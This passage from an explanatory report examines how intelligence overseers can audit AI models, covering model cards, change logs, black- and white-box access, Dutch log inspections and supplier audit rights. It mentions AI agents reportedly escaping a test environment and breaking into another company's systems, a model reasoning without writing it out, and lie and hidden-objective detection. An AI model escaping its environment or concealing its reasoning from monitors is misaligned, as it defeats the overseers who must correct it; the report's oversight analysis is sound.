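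In practice, IPCO uses the Scope as the basis for "information gathering discussions" during inspections, to learn how authorities use AI. This purpose is modest but sensible. UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers* reports that IPCO expects AI to have an early and significant effect on intelligence work, and an overseer needs to know what exists before it can choose what to inspect.

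Outsiders know much less, so Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what the tools can do. An overseer can instead require the agency to provide a list. Janjeva and colleagues suggested going further, with an annual count of the automated systems in use and a map of how they feed into one another. With the map, a reviewer could answer the question about model chains for the whole agency, whereas a file on one model can show only the links its developers knew about.

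### The records behind the answers

An official can answer most of the Aid's questions with a confident paragraph, but to check that answer a reviewer needs records made while people were building and using the model. The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2020 ethics framework is more useful than the Aid for this because more of its questions are about documentation. The framework is voluntary guidance, and C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020) noted at the framework's launch that it was hard to verify whether the agencies followed it, because there were many of them and their missions differed.

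| Record | Question it answers | What a reviewer cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | What is the model for, and what is it not for? | Whether analysts are using it for something its developers never tested |
| Dataset provenance | Where did the examples and labels come from, and under what authority? | Whether the agency could lawfully train on them, and whether the labels are independent of the model |
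| Test report | How often did this version err, and on which cases? | Whether a claimed error rate is true |
| Change log | Which version was running on a given day? | Which model flagged a particular person |
| Threshold settings | What score put someone on the list, and who chose it? | Whether the tested error rate applies to that list |
| Record of action | Who saw the result, what did they do, and what did they later learn? | Whether human checks caught mistakes, and who is answerable |

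A model card is a short summary of a model in a standard format. Researchers, mostly at Google, proposed model cards in 2019, and the panel expects agencies to have one. The most useful entry for an inspector is often the list of unsuitable uses. If the card lists use on people with no trading history as unsuitable, and the log shows that analysts ran the model on students, the inspector has a finding without doing any statistics. The U.S. Intelligence Community similarly asks developers to document the uses they did not design a model for.

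The American questions about versions are the best published ones. They include whether an auditor could tell "which version was in use at any given moment in time", and which version drew on which data and produced which results. Suppose an inspector asks in September why a trader came seventh on a list in April. The current model gives the trader a score of 0.4, well below the threshold. Without a change log, the inspector can't tell whether the April model scored the trader differently, whether the trader's records have changed since, or whether an analyst added the name by hand.

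The agency would need the old model and the trader's records as they stood that day to repeat the April result exactly, but it may have to delete those records to protect privacy. Saving every score would be worse for privacy, because it would leave a permanent ranking of two million people by how suspicious they looked. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full details of each person the model flags for as long as the agency keeps the lead, and to keep a small random sample of everyone else's records for the next inspection. The sample should be large enough to check that the model ran as described, though far too small to find the missed buyers.

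Each record should also identify who is responsible. The U.S. Intelligence Community asks who the "accountable human" is, whether that person knows they are accountable, and how responsibility passes to someone else. These questions are useful in an agency where staff change posts every two or three years. The record must show what authority the person had at the time, which the Dutch services' access logs often failed to show.

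Records have the largest gaps when an agency buys a model. The American guidance includes questions about how much an agency must know before it approves a model, and what follows if the supplier treats its methods as proprietary. If the supplier won't disclose the training data, the card should say so. A reviewer who sees "supplier refused" can ask for more tests, for example, but may assume an empty box was left blank by mistake.

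### A sample record and its gap

Six months after the missile-parts model goes into use, the agency retrains it. An inspector receives this card for the new version:

| Entry | Version 2 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Rank traders by likeness to known buyers of missile parts, for an analyst to check |
| Not to be used for | Arrests, watchlists, or people with no trading history |
| Training data | 320 confirmed buyers, 40,000 other traders |
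| Test data | 80 confirmed buyers, 10,000 other traders, none of them used in training |
| Test results at threshold 0.90 | Flags 72 of 80 buyers (90%) and 10 of 10,000 others (0.1%) |
| Version 1, same threshold | Flagged 32 of 40 buyers (80%) and 10 of 10,000 others (0.1%) |
| Next retraining | In six months |

This card is good by most standards and shows a clear improvement. But the agency started with 200 confirmed buyers and now has 400, and the panel's question about model chains should lead the inspector to ask where the additional 200 came from.

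The provenance record shows that they were people whom version 1 had flagged and analysts had then marked "confirmed". The developers put 160 of them into the training data and 40 into the test. Version 2 flags all 40 of these, as expected, since an earlier version of the same model had flagged them too. It flags 32 of the 40 original test buyers, exactly as many as version 1 did. The whole improvement from 80% to 90% comes from adding the 40 previously flagged people to the test.

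The inspector then checks the records of action to see what "confirmed" meant. For 30 of the 200, customs officers or a foreign agency had supplied separate evidence. For the other 170, the file shows only that an analyst opened the lead, looked at the same shipping records that had produced the score, and clicked a button. Some of the 170 may well be buyers, but the agency has no independent evidence that they are, and it has now fitted a model to find more people like them.

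The agency could fix this fairly easily by giving analysts two buttons, "worth pursuing" and "confirmed by another source", and treating only people marked with the second as known buyers. It should also retest both versions on buyers neither had helped find.

### Do the documents describe the system that is running?

Developers write a model card when they finish a model. Analysts may then use the model for two years, with different settings and on data that nobody anticipated. An overseer who relies on the model card could therefore approve a system that differs from the one in use.

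British experience lends this objection some support. MI5 knew by 2016 about serious problems with data obtained under warrants, and its internal documents compared the problem areas to the "Wild West". According to Computer Weekly, MI5 failed to tell the home secretary or its overseers. In 2025 the BBC reported that false information from MI5 about a violent agent had led IPCO to rewrite a critical report, and IPCO said it had been "misled". Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International told Computer Weekly that overseers "must verify, not trust alone".

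In the "Wild West" case, though, fairly candid documents existed that the overseers had not seen. A reviewer should therefore ask for engineers' working papers, such as bug reports and messages about failed tests, as well as anything written for the inspection. The panel has a statutory power to demand documents and information but has never used it. Calder prefers to build trust with the agencies, which probably makes conversations franker but would not have exposed a problem that MI5 chose to keep quiet.

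In a more recent example, Martin (2026) reported in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that GCHQ had lost track of thousands of memory sticks, discs and other portable media, some of which may hold intercepted data. IPCO had raised the underlying issues several years earlier. GCHQ acknowledged that its system had not been robust enough to track items "registered for use". If an agency can't find hardware it has registered, its register of models deserves some scepticism too, especially since copying a model leaves the original in place. A register is still useful, because if GCHQ had never listed the devices, it would be much harder to notice that they were missing.

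Records of models can work in the same way. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, starts its audits by checking that an organisation has suitable procedures, then verifies that staff follow them and tests whether the controls work, according to its *A guide to AI audits*. The auditors learn from the documents what should happen, so they know what to test.

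They also save time, which overseers are short of. IPCO contracts each of the panel's six members for 20 days a year, or 120 days in all, to advise on about 600 public authorities (Calder works more than the contract requires). On inspections, members help inspectors phrase technical questions and understand the answers. Members can do much more of this if they have read the change log beforehand.

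Records are harder to get wrong when software makes them automatically. Each time someone runs the model, software can log the version, threshold and number of flags, and store the log where analysts can't edit it. It can also record a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. People still have to write the explanations, and an inspector should be suspicious if the same paragraph appears on the cards of two different models.

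In the example, the card gives a false positive rate of 0.1%, so each run over two million people should flag roughly 2,000 of them. Suppose the log shows that nearly every run did, but one in June flagged 11,000. Someone may have lowered the threshold, the shipping data may have changed, or analysts may have run a version that nobody had tested. Without the card's figure for comparison, the inspector would have had little reason to pick that run out of hundreds. The log also identifies who started the June run, so the inspector knows whom to interview and can ask the agency to repeat the run.

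## Can overseers examine the model itself?

What the inspector learns from repeating the June run depends on how much access to the model the agency gives. The agency could send a page of results, let the inspector type in test cases, or hand over the model file. With black-box access, an auditor can only enter inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's code, parameters and internal workings. Anything in between is grey-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how developers built and deployed the model, such as documents and training data.

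### Five levels of access

For intelligence work, it helps to distinguish more finely between kinds of access. Overseers might be able to read documents, see past outputs, run their own inputs, inspect the code and parameters, or examine the training data and retrain the model.

The inspector learns from the documents what the missile-parts model is for and which test results the developers wrote down, but can't tell from them whether the file on the server is the model the documents describe.

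Past outputs are evidence of what the model did. Suppose 30% of the 2,000 traders on a list it produced have family in one country, compared with 5% of all traders. The inspector can see the imbalance but not its cause. The model may count family ties against people, or these traders may simply use the same ports as the real buyers. Past outputs also cover only the cases the agency ran and kept.

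An inspector who can run the model can test the first explanation. The inspector copies 1,000 traders' records, removes only the family ties from each copy, and runs the model on both sets. If the average score falls from 0.62 to 0.41 without the ties, the score depends on them. The inspector still doesn't know why the model learned this or what else the score depends on.

If none of the 1,000 scores changes, the inspector can be 95% confident that the entry affects the score in fewer than about 0.3% of such records. The model could still be inferring family ties from a surname or address, which the inspector did not change. Some edited records will also be implausible, such as one that shows no family abroad but weekly calls to cousins there. The inspector also cannot test every possible record, because a model with 60 yes-or-no entries has about 10^18 of them, and running them all at a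 million a second would take more than 36,000 years.

With the code and parameters, the inspector can follow the calculation and run a copy of the model without the agency's help. The code also shows what happens before and after the model runs. For example, one line might remove everyone on an exempt list, or add 0.2 to the score of anyone with a certain nationality. The inspector still can't tell from the parameters why training produced those values.

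To test whether the training data explains the model's reliance on family ties, the inspector needs that data and the means to retrain the model. If many of the confirmed buyers in the data came from one investigation into a diaspora, the inspector can remove them, retrain, and see whether family ties still matter. The inspector should first retrain a few times on the full data to learn how much the model's list changes by chance. This is the most intrusive level of access because the inspector handles everyone's records. For a large language model, retraining would also cost far more than any overseer could afford.

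### Is testing from outside enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. A tester can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and tends to find the failures somebody thought to look for. Suppose a corrupt developer has made the missile-parts model ignore any shipment by one company. If there are ten million company numbers and the tester tries 10,000 at random, the chance of including that company is 0.1%.

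White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. The auditor can calculate which small change to an input would push the result furthest in the wrong direction, make that change, and repeat. Without the parameters, the auditor has to estimate the direction from many queries. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers first used open models to develop some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4. They also warn that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

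The main counter-argument is that a model's outcomes matter more than its internals. A freight agent whom the model wrongly flags has the same complaint whichever weights caused it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than stronger access. This position is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues want, since the paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access. Google went further in 2021, telling the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Judging by outcomes is harder in intelligence work, because agencies seldom learn whom their models missed.

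Recent experiments suggest that the value of access depends on the question an auditor is trying to answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each auditor had access to, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

For one task, Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers, and the auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Seeing inside the classifiers reduced the auditor's error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

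Access mattered much more when the auditor had to catch a cheating developer, who answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured success as the chance that the auditor would rate a faked answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only yes-or-no predictions, auditors stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made. Access to the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, access to the internal layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input by another 0.05.

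These were small artificial models with five inputs each, and a better auditor might do more with the same access. Still, the cheating task closely resembles a real problem in intelligence oversight, where the agency often runs the test. An inspector who sends over 500 records and receives 500 yes-or-no answers can't tell from the answers alone whether they came from the model analysts use. One easy precaution is to include old cases whose scores are already in a log the agency can't edit. A substitute model would have to reproduce those scores too to go undetected.

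Evidence from inside a model can also mislead. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) describes a trial on 60 cases in which internal evidence from a small language model changed what AI-assisted audit reports cited. The paper cautions that citing such evidence does not make it valid, and does not claim that access to a model's internals generally improves audits. As a control, the researchers paired some cases with internal evidence from other cases. Inspectors could test themselves the same way, and should not rely on internal evidence if they find the mismatched evidence just as convincing.

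An overseer with routine questions about error rates and differences between groups should usually ask for more data before asking for the model's weights. The case for examining the model's internals is much stronger when the overseer suspects a hidden rule, a rare failure or a false answer.

### What can the internals show?

A simple classifier can be quite easy to read. Suppose the missile-parts model uses four yes-or-no facts, each worth 1 if true and 0 if not:

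z = −3.5 + 2.0 × (new company) + 1.5 × (machine tools) + 1.0 × (port) + 1.4 × (family ties)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A trader with all four facts has z = 2.4 and a score of 0.92, just above the threshold of 0.90. Without family ties, the same trader scores 0.73, and no combination of three facts scores above 0.80. The inspector can therefore work out from five numbers that the model will never flag a trader without family in the region, however suspicious the shipments. This is unfair to the families, and it gives any buyer without relatives there an easy way to avoid being flagged.

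An inspector without the weights could learn the same thing by trying all 16 combinations. For a weighted sum like this one, exact scores actually give the weights away, because

ln(score / (1 − score)) = z.

The inspector runs one record with every fact set to 0, then one record for each fact with only that fact set to 1. The difference in z between each of these records and the first is that fact's weight, so a model with 60 inputs takes 61 queries. This works only if the inspector knows that the model is a weighted sum and the agency provides the scores, not just the list of people flagged.

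Even readable weights can be hard to interpret. If nearly everyone who uses the port also has family nearby, training can split the weight between port use and family ties in many ways with almost the same results. A small weight on family ties is then weak evidence that the model treats those families fairly.

Nobody can read the billions of weights in a large language model in this way. Researchers instead record the model's internal activity as it processes text and look for patterns that match something a person would recognise. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from that activity.

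Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. If no classifier could work out a user's politics from the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than sample conversations. An inspector could use the same method to check whether a model that summarises intercepted messages treats speakers differently by religion. If a classifier can predict the speaker's religion, the inspector has learned only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, the inspector would have to alter that part of the internal activity and see whether the summaries change. A classifier's failure is not conclusive either, since a better one might succeed.

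Full access to a model can reveal things that queries miss. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. The successful team had the training data as well as the weights, so it is hard to say how much the weights helped.

Goyal and colleagues also tested how well auditors could detect lies by four open language models. With 3,000 examples but no access to internal layers, the auditors scored 0.90 on the same scale as before. With only 100 examples and access to the layer nearest the output, they scored 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and that layer, 0.98. Access to deeper layers added very little on average. But when the best-equipped auditors were tested on kinds of lie absent from their training data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind some did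 no better than guessing. More access sometimes made this worse, perhaps because the auditors had learned the peculiarities of the lies they trained on. An overseer should therefore be wary of a lie detector that has passed only its developer's own tests.

Companies that build the largest models face the same difficulty. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long had a team trying to explain completely how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now puts more of its effort into research that should help with safety within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering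 a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Anthropic has complete access to its own models and employs specialists who study them full time. An overseer with a few part-time advisers is unlikely to get more from the same tools. The overseer could reasonably use these tools to find suspicious behaviour and then confirm it with ordinary tests, but should not treat an internal scan that found nothing as a reason to approve a language model.

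Inspectors may also come to learn less from reading only what a model writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If an agency offers a model's written reasoning as the explanation for a lead, the inspector can't assume the explanation is complete.

### Legal powers and their use

Several overseers could probably already demand much of this access from an agency. Section 235 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a Judicial Commissioner carry out any investigations, inspections and audits they consider appropriate. Officials must provide the documents, information and assistance that the commissioner requires, including access to "apparatus, systems or other facilities or services". The Act doesn't mention models, but this wording seems broad enough to require an agency to open the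 code or run an inspector's test cases.

The other laws in this table also predate most of the current interest in machine learning, and they have different weak points.

| Overseer | What the law provides | A limit that matters for models |
|---|---|---|
| UK Judicial Commissioners | Documents, information, assistance and access to systems | The list of people who must help does not name software suppliers as such |
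| Dutch oversight committee (CTIVD) | Any information and cooperation it considers necessary, and direct access to the services' data | The duty to open systems falls on the services, not their suppliers |
| Inspector general of the US intelligence community | Agencies' records and staff, contractors' employees, and subpoenas for outsiders' documents | The director of national intelligence can stop an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must explain this to Congress |
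| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | Any information in a department's possession or control, except cabinet confidences | A supplier may hold the weights, beyond the department's control |

An overseer with a right to information may still not get it promptly. In 2023 the British foreign secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. According to IPCO, the commissioner challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024. Section 235 itself sets no penalty for refusing.

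The best-documented British example of technical access concerns data storage rather than a model. In November 2018, IPCO found serious deficiencies in MI5's "technical environment" with the help of its Technology Advisory Panel. Computer Weekly reports that inspectors, again with the panel's help, spent 48 days at MI5 over four inspections between March and September 2019. Overseers can evidently spend weeks examining an agency's systems when something has gone badly wrong.

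Since then, panel members have joined inspections of all three British intelligence agencies. After an inspection of GCHQ in 2021, they took part in further technical discussions at the inspectors' request. In April 2023, two members went to a regional police unit to see a demonstration of software built by an outside developer. That November, two members joined inspectors at a GCHQ workshop on AI.

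The public record seldom includes more than the names of the places overseers visited. IPCO's account of its work on AI in 2024 describes conversations with authorities about how they use the technology, but mentions no inspector running test cases through a model or examining its parameters. Inspectors may have done either in secret. A workshop or demonstration gives them weaker access than these checks would, because the host usually chooses what to show.

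Few people can do this work. Panel members need the highest level of security vetting, and IPCO invites candidates instead of advertising. In 2025 three of the six members were academics, and at least two of the others had worked at GCHQ. IPCO now lists five members. Former insiders know how the agencies work and which questions to ask, but their careers also support the criticism that the panel is too close to the people it advises on.

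The agencies can also influence whom overseers hire. IPCO once tried to hire Eric Kind, an expert on the Investigatory Powers Act, as head of investigations. MI5 objected that Kind's work with privacy groups raised doubts about whether he could be trusted with classified material, and the Home Office refused clearance. A court later found the refusal unfair, but by then IPCO had abandoned the appointment. If agencies can block people who have worked with their critics, overseers will find it even harder to recruit independent technologists.

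Cost is also a constraint. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, while the three intelligence agencies had £4.5 billion between them in 2024/25. Reading the weights of every model would be a poor use of IPCO's money. IPCO could reserve the deepest access for models that score people in large datasets or contribute to arrests and strikes.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for agencies to keep cleared overseers from examining a model, since they already read warrants that name targets. The risk that someone steals a copy is more serious. A person with a stolen courier-detection model could keep adjusting a false travel history until its score fell below the threshold. An agency can reduce this risk by having inspectors work on its premises, as they already do with other secret material.

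### The double black box

The law professor Ashley Deeks described the combination of a secret agency and an opaque model in her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. In a podcast of the same name about the book, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) explain that the first box is traditional national security secrecy and the second is the AI inside it.

Patel (2025) reviewed the book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* and summarised how this affects each of the usual checks on American agencies. Government lawyers have to judge whether an operation is legal, but will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know that an important intelligence report came from an AI tool, so they may not know what to investigate. Deeks adds that they may have little interest in oversight anyway, because both parties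 regard AI as essential to competing with China.

Clearance can get an overseer past the secrecy that keeps the public out, but it doesn't reveal how the model reaches its results, which the agency may not understand either. Secrecy and opacity also make each other worse. Independent researchers often discover flaws in public AI systems, but they can't test a classified model, so a few cleared people have to do work that would otherwise fall to thousands. *Access Denied* (2025) found that outside auditors have trouble getting enough good data even for commercial systems.

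Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk uses of national security AI and require agencies to report them to Congress, much as they report covert action. Other proposals include a joint congressional committee on AI and an expert board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Patel broadly supports more reporting but points out that existing reporting frameworks assume separate, identifiable actions. An AI model may run all day in the background, so Congress would have to decide which of its results count as reportable events.

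Deeks expects judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to ask about a model's training data, parameters and error rates when the government wants to monitor an individual. Patel is not sure that they would, and suggests that Congress could require the disclosure. That seems safer than relying on judges to ask. The error rates would probably help the judges most, since a court without technical staff could do little with a list of parameters.

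### When the agency can't see inside either

Outsiders could, at least in principle, ask an agency to let them examine a model it built. But many agencies will increasingly use models they have bought, particularly in the United States, where the June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 orders them to make advanced commercial models widely available.

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an organisation that uses another company's model typically has grey-box access. It can examine its prompts and standing instructions, its logs, the documents the model looked up, and the actions the model took through other software, but not the model's weights or training data. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident has even less access at first and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

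An overseer with full rights of access to an agency can still be unable to examine a model held by an outside company, because the agency has nothing more to hand over. The British duty to assist covers some companies, including telecoms operators and others whom the law can oblige to help carry out a warrant, but a supplier of language models could fall outside it. The American inspector general can subpoena a company's documents, which is useful but no substitute for running tests on its servers.

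*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making AI companies more restrictive about their data and designs. When OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, the only outside inquiry was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could pursue only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove anything non-public from their report. An intelligence overseer who relies on a supplier's goodwill might not get much more access.

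The simplest remedy is to put audit rights in the contract. The agency could require the supplier to let named, cleared overseers query the exact version in use, see the supplier's own test results, and question its engineers. It should negotiate these rights while the supplier still wants the sale. The overseer should also be able to use them directly, because an agency that wants to avoid an audit has little reason to enforce them. A dominant supplier may still refuse or charge heavily.

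Escrow lets an overseer examine the model later. The supplier deposits a copy with a neutral organisation, which releases it under agreed conditions, such as a serious error or the supplier's bankruptcy. The copy has to match the model that analysts used, so the agency should record the model's digital fingerprint, and the supplier has to make a new deposit with every update. An inspector also needs expensive hardware and specialised software to run a large language model. Unless the supplier deposits the training data too, the inspector may be able to reproduce a bad result but not find its cause.

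An inspector could test a supplier's model at a cleared facility without being given a copy. The inspector's test cases may contain intelligence that the supplier's staff aren't allowed to see, and the supplier doesn't want the inspector to leave with the model's weights. Both could bring their material to an isolated computer that neither can copy from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such "clean rooms", along with "clean teams" of people who see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for on-site work. It employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

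Remote access can also go beyond questions and answers. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors could run white-box tests on the supplier's servers without copying the parameters. In another version, auditors would develop their tests on a mock model they can fully access, then submit them to run on the real one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still difficult, because some results would let a determined auditor reconstruct the model.

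Agencies could avoid part of the problem by choosing models that inspectors can examine. If an agency downloads an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters, an inspector can examine and run it without the developer's permission, although the training data usually remains private. For scoring people, a small model that the agency trains itself may be accurate enough and far easier to inspect. The agency could use closed commercial models only for work that someone can check against the original, such as translation.

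## What have inspections of automated analysis found?

Overseers with strong powers of access do not always get as far as examining the model. In some of the most detailed inspections on public record, Dutch overseers spent much of their time on the more basic problem of finding out who had run an analysis, on which data and with whose permission.

The overseer was CTIVD, the committee that reviews the two Dutch services, the AIVD and MIVD. An intelligence act that took effect on 1 May 2018 regulated automated data analysis in the Netherlands for the first time. The act covers everything from simple look-ups to profiling, and most of this analysis needs no special permission. But when a service analyses metadata from bulk interception (who contacted whom, when and where) to identify people or organisations, the responsible minister must first give permission, and an independent board, the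 TIB, must find that permission lawful.

### Two checks of the logs

CTIVD's technical specialists checked twice whether staff had complied with the stricter rule. They wanted to know whether staff had analysed metadata without permission, and whether the committee could tell if they had. In October and November 2018 they examined the logs of three applications: one for searching, one for mapping networks of contacts, and one for writing database queries. They could not tell from these logs whether the analysis had been lawful.

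In September 2019 they tried again with two of the same applications, four others on the AIVD's network, and one at the MIVD. CTIVD's *Voortgangsrapportage III* (2019), the committee's third progress report on the new act, describes the results.

The method was to match each logged action to a permission. Suppose an analyst maps the contacts of 300 phone numbers. The inspector needs to know who did it, when, for which investigation, with which datasets and by what kind of analysis, and then has to find a permission that covers all five. CTIVD wanted software to do most of this matching because there are too many actions to check by hand. But even small gaps in the logs can leave many entries incomplete. If each of the five details were present in 90% of entries and the gaps fell at random, only 59% of the entries would have all five.

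| Application | What the 2019 check found |
|---|---|
| Network analysis (checked in 2018) | Better logs, with the sources of each result, but no record of which data the analyst had included. In a few cases inspectors could not trace the employee |
| Database queries (checked in 2018) | No improvement, and a few queries only partly recorded |
| Two tools for almost any kind of analysis | No log of what staff did, and no complete list of users |
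| Two search tools | No information to help inspectors interpret the logs, and no record of whether results included bulk-intercepted data |
| The MIVD's tool for intercepted data | A built-in audit function and good access records, which the service did not yet use for internal checks |

The two tools without logs were also the most flexible. If staff were running learned models at the time, tools like these would have been a natural place to run them.

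The inspectors also asked for lists showing which datasets came from bulk interception and which staff had access to which datasets and applications. These lists were not available for the applications on the AIVD's network. The AIVD supplied a file showing who worked in which team, but it was incomplete, covered only current team membership, and was not linked to any permissions.

CTIVD had just enough information to check one application. A few AIVD and MIVD employees in an operational team had used the network tool on bulk-intercepted metadata. CTIVD could find no permission that covered this use and judged it unlawful. By then, the AIVD had itself discovered unlawful analysis and begun its own investigation.

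This breach may have been unusually easy to spot because the TIB had so far rejected all of the AIVD's requests for this kind of analysis, so AIVD staff had no valid permission for it. The few cases found are also a minimum, because nobody could run the same check on the tools that kept no logs.

The requests failed because they were not specific enough. A broad request lets a service run many different analyses without asking again, while a narrow one gives the minister and the board something definite to judge. CTIVD expected a request to identify the investigation, the purpose, the kinds of analysis and the datasets. France's commission has a similar problem with its algorithms, but in the Dutch case the services' own systems also could not show whether staff had stayed within a permission.

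Technical limitations hindered CTIVD's inspectors more than secrecy did. CTIVD praised the help from the AIVD's technical specialists, and the inspectors got the logs they asked for when they existed. At the MIVD, outdated computer systems prevented them from looking as deeply. The committee concluded that neither adequate internal control nor effective outside oversight of this kind of analysis was possible yet.

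### An unfinished check and a lower risk rating

CTIVD planned a further check for early 2020, this time of the general category of automated analysis that needs no special permission, but the coronavirus pandemic interrupted the check. CTIVD's *Voortgangsrapportage IV* (2020), the last of the progress reports, therefore relies partly on provisional findings.

The Dutch services had adopted policies but mostly lacked working instructions, and staff had no concrete guidance on how to apply the act's general rules on careful data processing. Internal controls and uniform working methods were often missing. CTIVD concluded that automated analysis in the broad sense was "niet toetsbaar", meaning that nobody could verify whether it followed the rules.

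The same report includes a demanding standard for models. Under their general duty of care, the services must periodically check how their models and algorithms work at every stage, from development to use. They must also build in feedback so they can adjust a model when its results are wrong. An inspector could use this duty to ask for the date and result of a model's last check. CTIVD published no such result for any model, and few may have existed, since the services often lacked internal controls altogether.

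Even so, the committee lowered its risk rating for general automated analysis from high to medium. The rating for intercepted metadata stayed at medium. The services had carried out an extensive impact analysis, put two project leaders in charge of further work, and set up a joint compliance team to develop dashboards for monitoring how staff used data. These improvements were real but mostly preparatory. The rating is CTIVD's estimate of how likely unlawful conduct is, so the lower rating does not mean that anyone had found the analysis to be more accurate, or even more often lawful.

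The services and the committee also disagreed about what counted as automated analysis. The services and their ministers wanted to treat simple queries separately from complex techniques. CTIVD and the TIB objected that several simple queries, combined, can seriously intrude on someone's privacy. For example, an analyst can learn a great deal about someone through simple searches for a phone's owner, its location each night, and the other phones at the same address.

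The overseers have the better argument on privacy. But because the category includes both telephone look-ups and profiling models, a reader of the progress reports can't tell how many of the analyses, if any, involved a learned model.

The later history of the logs is only partly known. The access logs that CTIVD criticised in June 2026 concern different data under different rules, so the services may well have fixed some of the faults from 2019. Still, the similarity between the two sets of faults is discouraging after nearly eight years.

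### Search tools that the services did not understand

CTIVD's *Automated OSINT* (2021) reviews commercial tools for open-source intelligence (OSINT). An analyst enters a name or phone number, and the tool can search hundreds of sources at once. Besides news sites and social media, these can include stolen account data and phone locations collected through advertisements. Suppliers sometimes merge such material into a single dataset with billions of records. The tools also analyse text, networks and locations, but CTIVD does not say whether any of them used machine learning.

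The inspectors interviewed staff, read policies and working documents, and studied commercial products. They covered July 2020 to March 2021 and asked whether the services understood the tools and the data behind them well enough to follow the law. They chose not to examine how staff had used the tools in particular cases, because their preliminary work had shown that the services paid little attention to data-processing rules when buying the tools, which already made later breaches likely.

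Another, practical reason was that staff did not always record ordinary searches that found nothing. This would spoil most attempts to measure how well a tool works. Suppose analysts search for 1,000 people and find a matching profile for 300. If they record only the successes, an inspector sees 300 searches and 300 matches. Reviewers also cannot ask why the other 700 people's names were run through a database of leaked accounts.

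CTIVD's answer to its main question was no. The services had considered whether the tools would be useful and whether using them might expose an operation, but had not assessed proportionality before using them. They also had not adequately checked whether the data was reliable. The source and accuracy of the information were not always clear, particularly for location data and merged datasets, and suppliers could be reluctant to explain.

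When staff doubted a result, they compared it with another tool or source. They also cited the underlying sources in their reports. CTIVD considered these precautions positive but not enough.

Comparing sources works only if they are independent. If two suppliers each link a phone number to the wrong person 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same number only 1% of the time. But if both copied their links from the same leaked file, they will always agree and still be wrong 10% of the time. An analyst can't tell these situations apart without knowing where the suppliers got their data, and the services had often not found this out.

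Dutch law requires permission for "systematic" open-source research, meaning research likely to give a more or less complete picture of some part of a person's private life. The MIVD used this power with an automated tool 73 times in the nine months, and the AIVD used it once. AIVD staff also used one of the tools in operations twice while it was still being tested. Reviewers should therefore consider that a tool may affect people even during testing.

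Both services had also defined systematic research too narrowly. The AIVD's policy was that a single search on a target's name could never be systematic, although one search with these tools might return someone's social media accounts, old passwords and movements together. The MIVD exempted "business information" about fighters, such as their methods and professional contacts. CTIVD found no legal basis for this exemption, and the MIVD removed it during the investigation, one of the clearest and quickest changes to come from these Dutch reviews.

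The committee found that the services obeyed the ban on automated decisions. Nobody acted against a person solely because of a search, since an employee first had to write a report on the results. The inspectors checked whether the services followed this procedure, but did not test how often the employee noticed a mistake.

CTIVD recommended that lawmakers create a clearer legal basis for such tools, and that the services take careful data processing into account when choosing and buying them. It also planned to work out temporary standards with the services, including for sources whose origin and accuracy they could not establish.

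### Innocent people and a faulty method at GCHQ

Dutch inspectors mostly found poor records. A recent British case involves the kind of error that such records are supposed to help catch.

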